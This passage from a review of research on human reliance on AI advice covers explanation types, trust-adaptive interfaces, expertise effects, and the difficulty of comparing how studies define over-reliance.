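Much of this is sensible, because a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, and the reviews are better evidence when the two disagree. But participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A shopper who reads only a misleading summary may not realise how much it has affected her. The products had no correct rating, so the experiment measured influence rather than over-reliance.

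### Different help for different tasks

Explanations can work well on one task and have no effect on another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 100 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing part of a pattern, and 80 others answered LSAT questions. The AI was right 60% of the time on both tasks.

On the visual puzzles, people scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI. Adding written explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no reliable difference. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same but their confidence rose.

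The LSAT results were very different.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

This is some of the strongest evidence that a model's reasons can help people think. If the explanations had only made people more compliant, they would have corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. The explanations probably helped because readers can compare a verbal argument with the passage in front of them, whereas they have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. Written directions through a maze did not help, possibly for the same reason.

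However, the explanations also came from different models. ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles. Explanations by human experts helped people much less on the same LSAT questions, so a verbal task is not enough on its own. Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers. The published test statistics for accuracy and error correction are also identical, so one may be a copying mistake.

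### Different help for different levels of trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the AI's help to how much each user trusted it. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then answered again. Afterward, they learned which answers were right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

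When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and possible objections to it when trust was above 8.

Showing users reasons for the AI's advice when their trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, and showing them objections to it when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing either kind of explanation every time worked less well, and always showing supporting reasons made doctors less accurate. On the science questions, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. Telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds had little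 effect.

These estimates come from groups of 20 to 30 people and depend on who reached high or low trust, which the earlier explanations could affect. The approach would also be hard to use outside an experiment, because few people would rate their trust after every answer and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer trust reliably from behaviour.

Users are sometimes right to distrust an AI. The AI was right on 64% to 71% of the problems, so persuading a doubtful user usually helped. But an assistant that argued for its answers whenever users doubted it would do the most harm when those answers were usually wrong.

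### The conditions side by side

The accuracy of the AI also determines whether a more cautious interface is worthwhile. Suppose an interface raises people's accuracy by *a* points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by *b* points when the AI is right. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the interface improves average accuracy only if

*p* < *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

In the 2021 meal experiment, forcing functions raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. They therefore improve average accuracy only if the AI is right less than 79% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would lower average accuracy by 2.6 points.

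This calculation assumes that people treat a good AI and a bad one alike, which is only partly true. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people relied more on a more accurate AI even though nobody had told them its accuracy.

Expertise also has mixed effects. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though not consistently. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors who disagreed with an AI adopted its diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. But when the professors rejected its advice, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases.

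The table sets the usual effect of each condition against the strongest result pointing the other way.

| Condition | Usual direction | Strongest contrary result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI shows a recommendation | People agree with it more, whether it is right or wrong | Clinicians treating simulated injured children switched to a right recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions |
| The AI adds written reasons | People agree more but are little more accurate | A language model's explanations raised LSAT accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% |
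| People judge first | People resist more wrong advice | Spillner and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong advice |
| Reasons are easy to check | Over-reliance falls | People accepted about 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves |
| The person has private information | The person can improve on the AI | Managers in the hiring game used the information slightly less after reading the AI's reasoning |
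| The AI is better than the person | The pair beats the person but not the AI | Face matchers who answered first scored 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5% |
| The user is an expert | Wrong advice does less harm | Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% on mammograms when the AI was wrong |
| People have time to think | Over-reliance falls | A 30-second limit did not increase reliance on a chatbot for reasoning puzzles |
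| People earn more for right answers | People reject more wrong advice | Payment restored less than a sixth of the lost "I don't know" answers about films |
| People get feedback | Explanations become more useful | Neutral and persuasive explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy despite feedback |

The quality of evidence varies across these rows. Researchers have often assigned recommendations and explanations at random, so the first two rows rest on direct comparisons. The evidence on feedback comes mostly from comparing different studies, and the puzzle experiment that doubled the rejection of wrong answers combined feedback with payment. The argument for private information is the clearest, but few experiments have tested it.

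### Which comparisons are unsafe

These studies also differ in how they define over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues counted every final answer that matched a wrong prediction, while Srinivasan and Thomason counted only people who had first disagreed with the AI. The study of default judgments counted cases where people with the assistant followed wrong advice but people without it had been right. In the face-matching experiment, changing the definition reversed the result.

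How often the AI is wrong also matters. The face-matching AI was wrong on 7.5% of pairs, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half the puzzles. People who have seen few errors have good reason to accept the next answer, so if they over-rely on the AI more often, their interface isn't necessarily worse.

Comparing the benefits of explanations across studies with different control groups is also risky. Haag found that AI predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support, but by only 0.09 over predictions alone. Treating the larger figure as the benefit of explanations would credit them with gains that came mostly from the predictions.

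Advice that people ask for isn't comparable with advice that appears automatically. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people could choose whether to see the AI's answer and asked for it on 27% of the face pairs. When they asked, they agreed with it more often than people did when it appeared by default. They probably asked when they were unsure, so the higher agreement doesn't mean that having the choice made them more deferential.

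Trust ratings don't reliably indicate how much people rely on AI. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between trust and reliance. Explanations raised reported trust among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and lowered it among those who saw the prediction immediately, but had no measurable effect on over-reliance in either group.

Even when the same person answers before and after seeing the AI's output, the AI may not be the cause of a changed answer. In the ear study, clinicians replaced 46 right diagnoses with wrong ones after seeing the AI's output. In 33 of those cases, the AI had agreed with the original diagnosis, so its recommendation is very unlikely to have caused the error. Some clinicians may have changed their minds on a second look, and measuring how often that happens would require a group that looked twice without AI.
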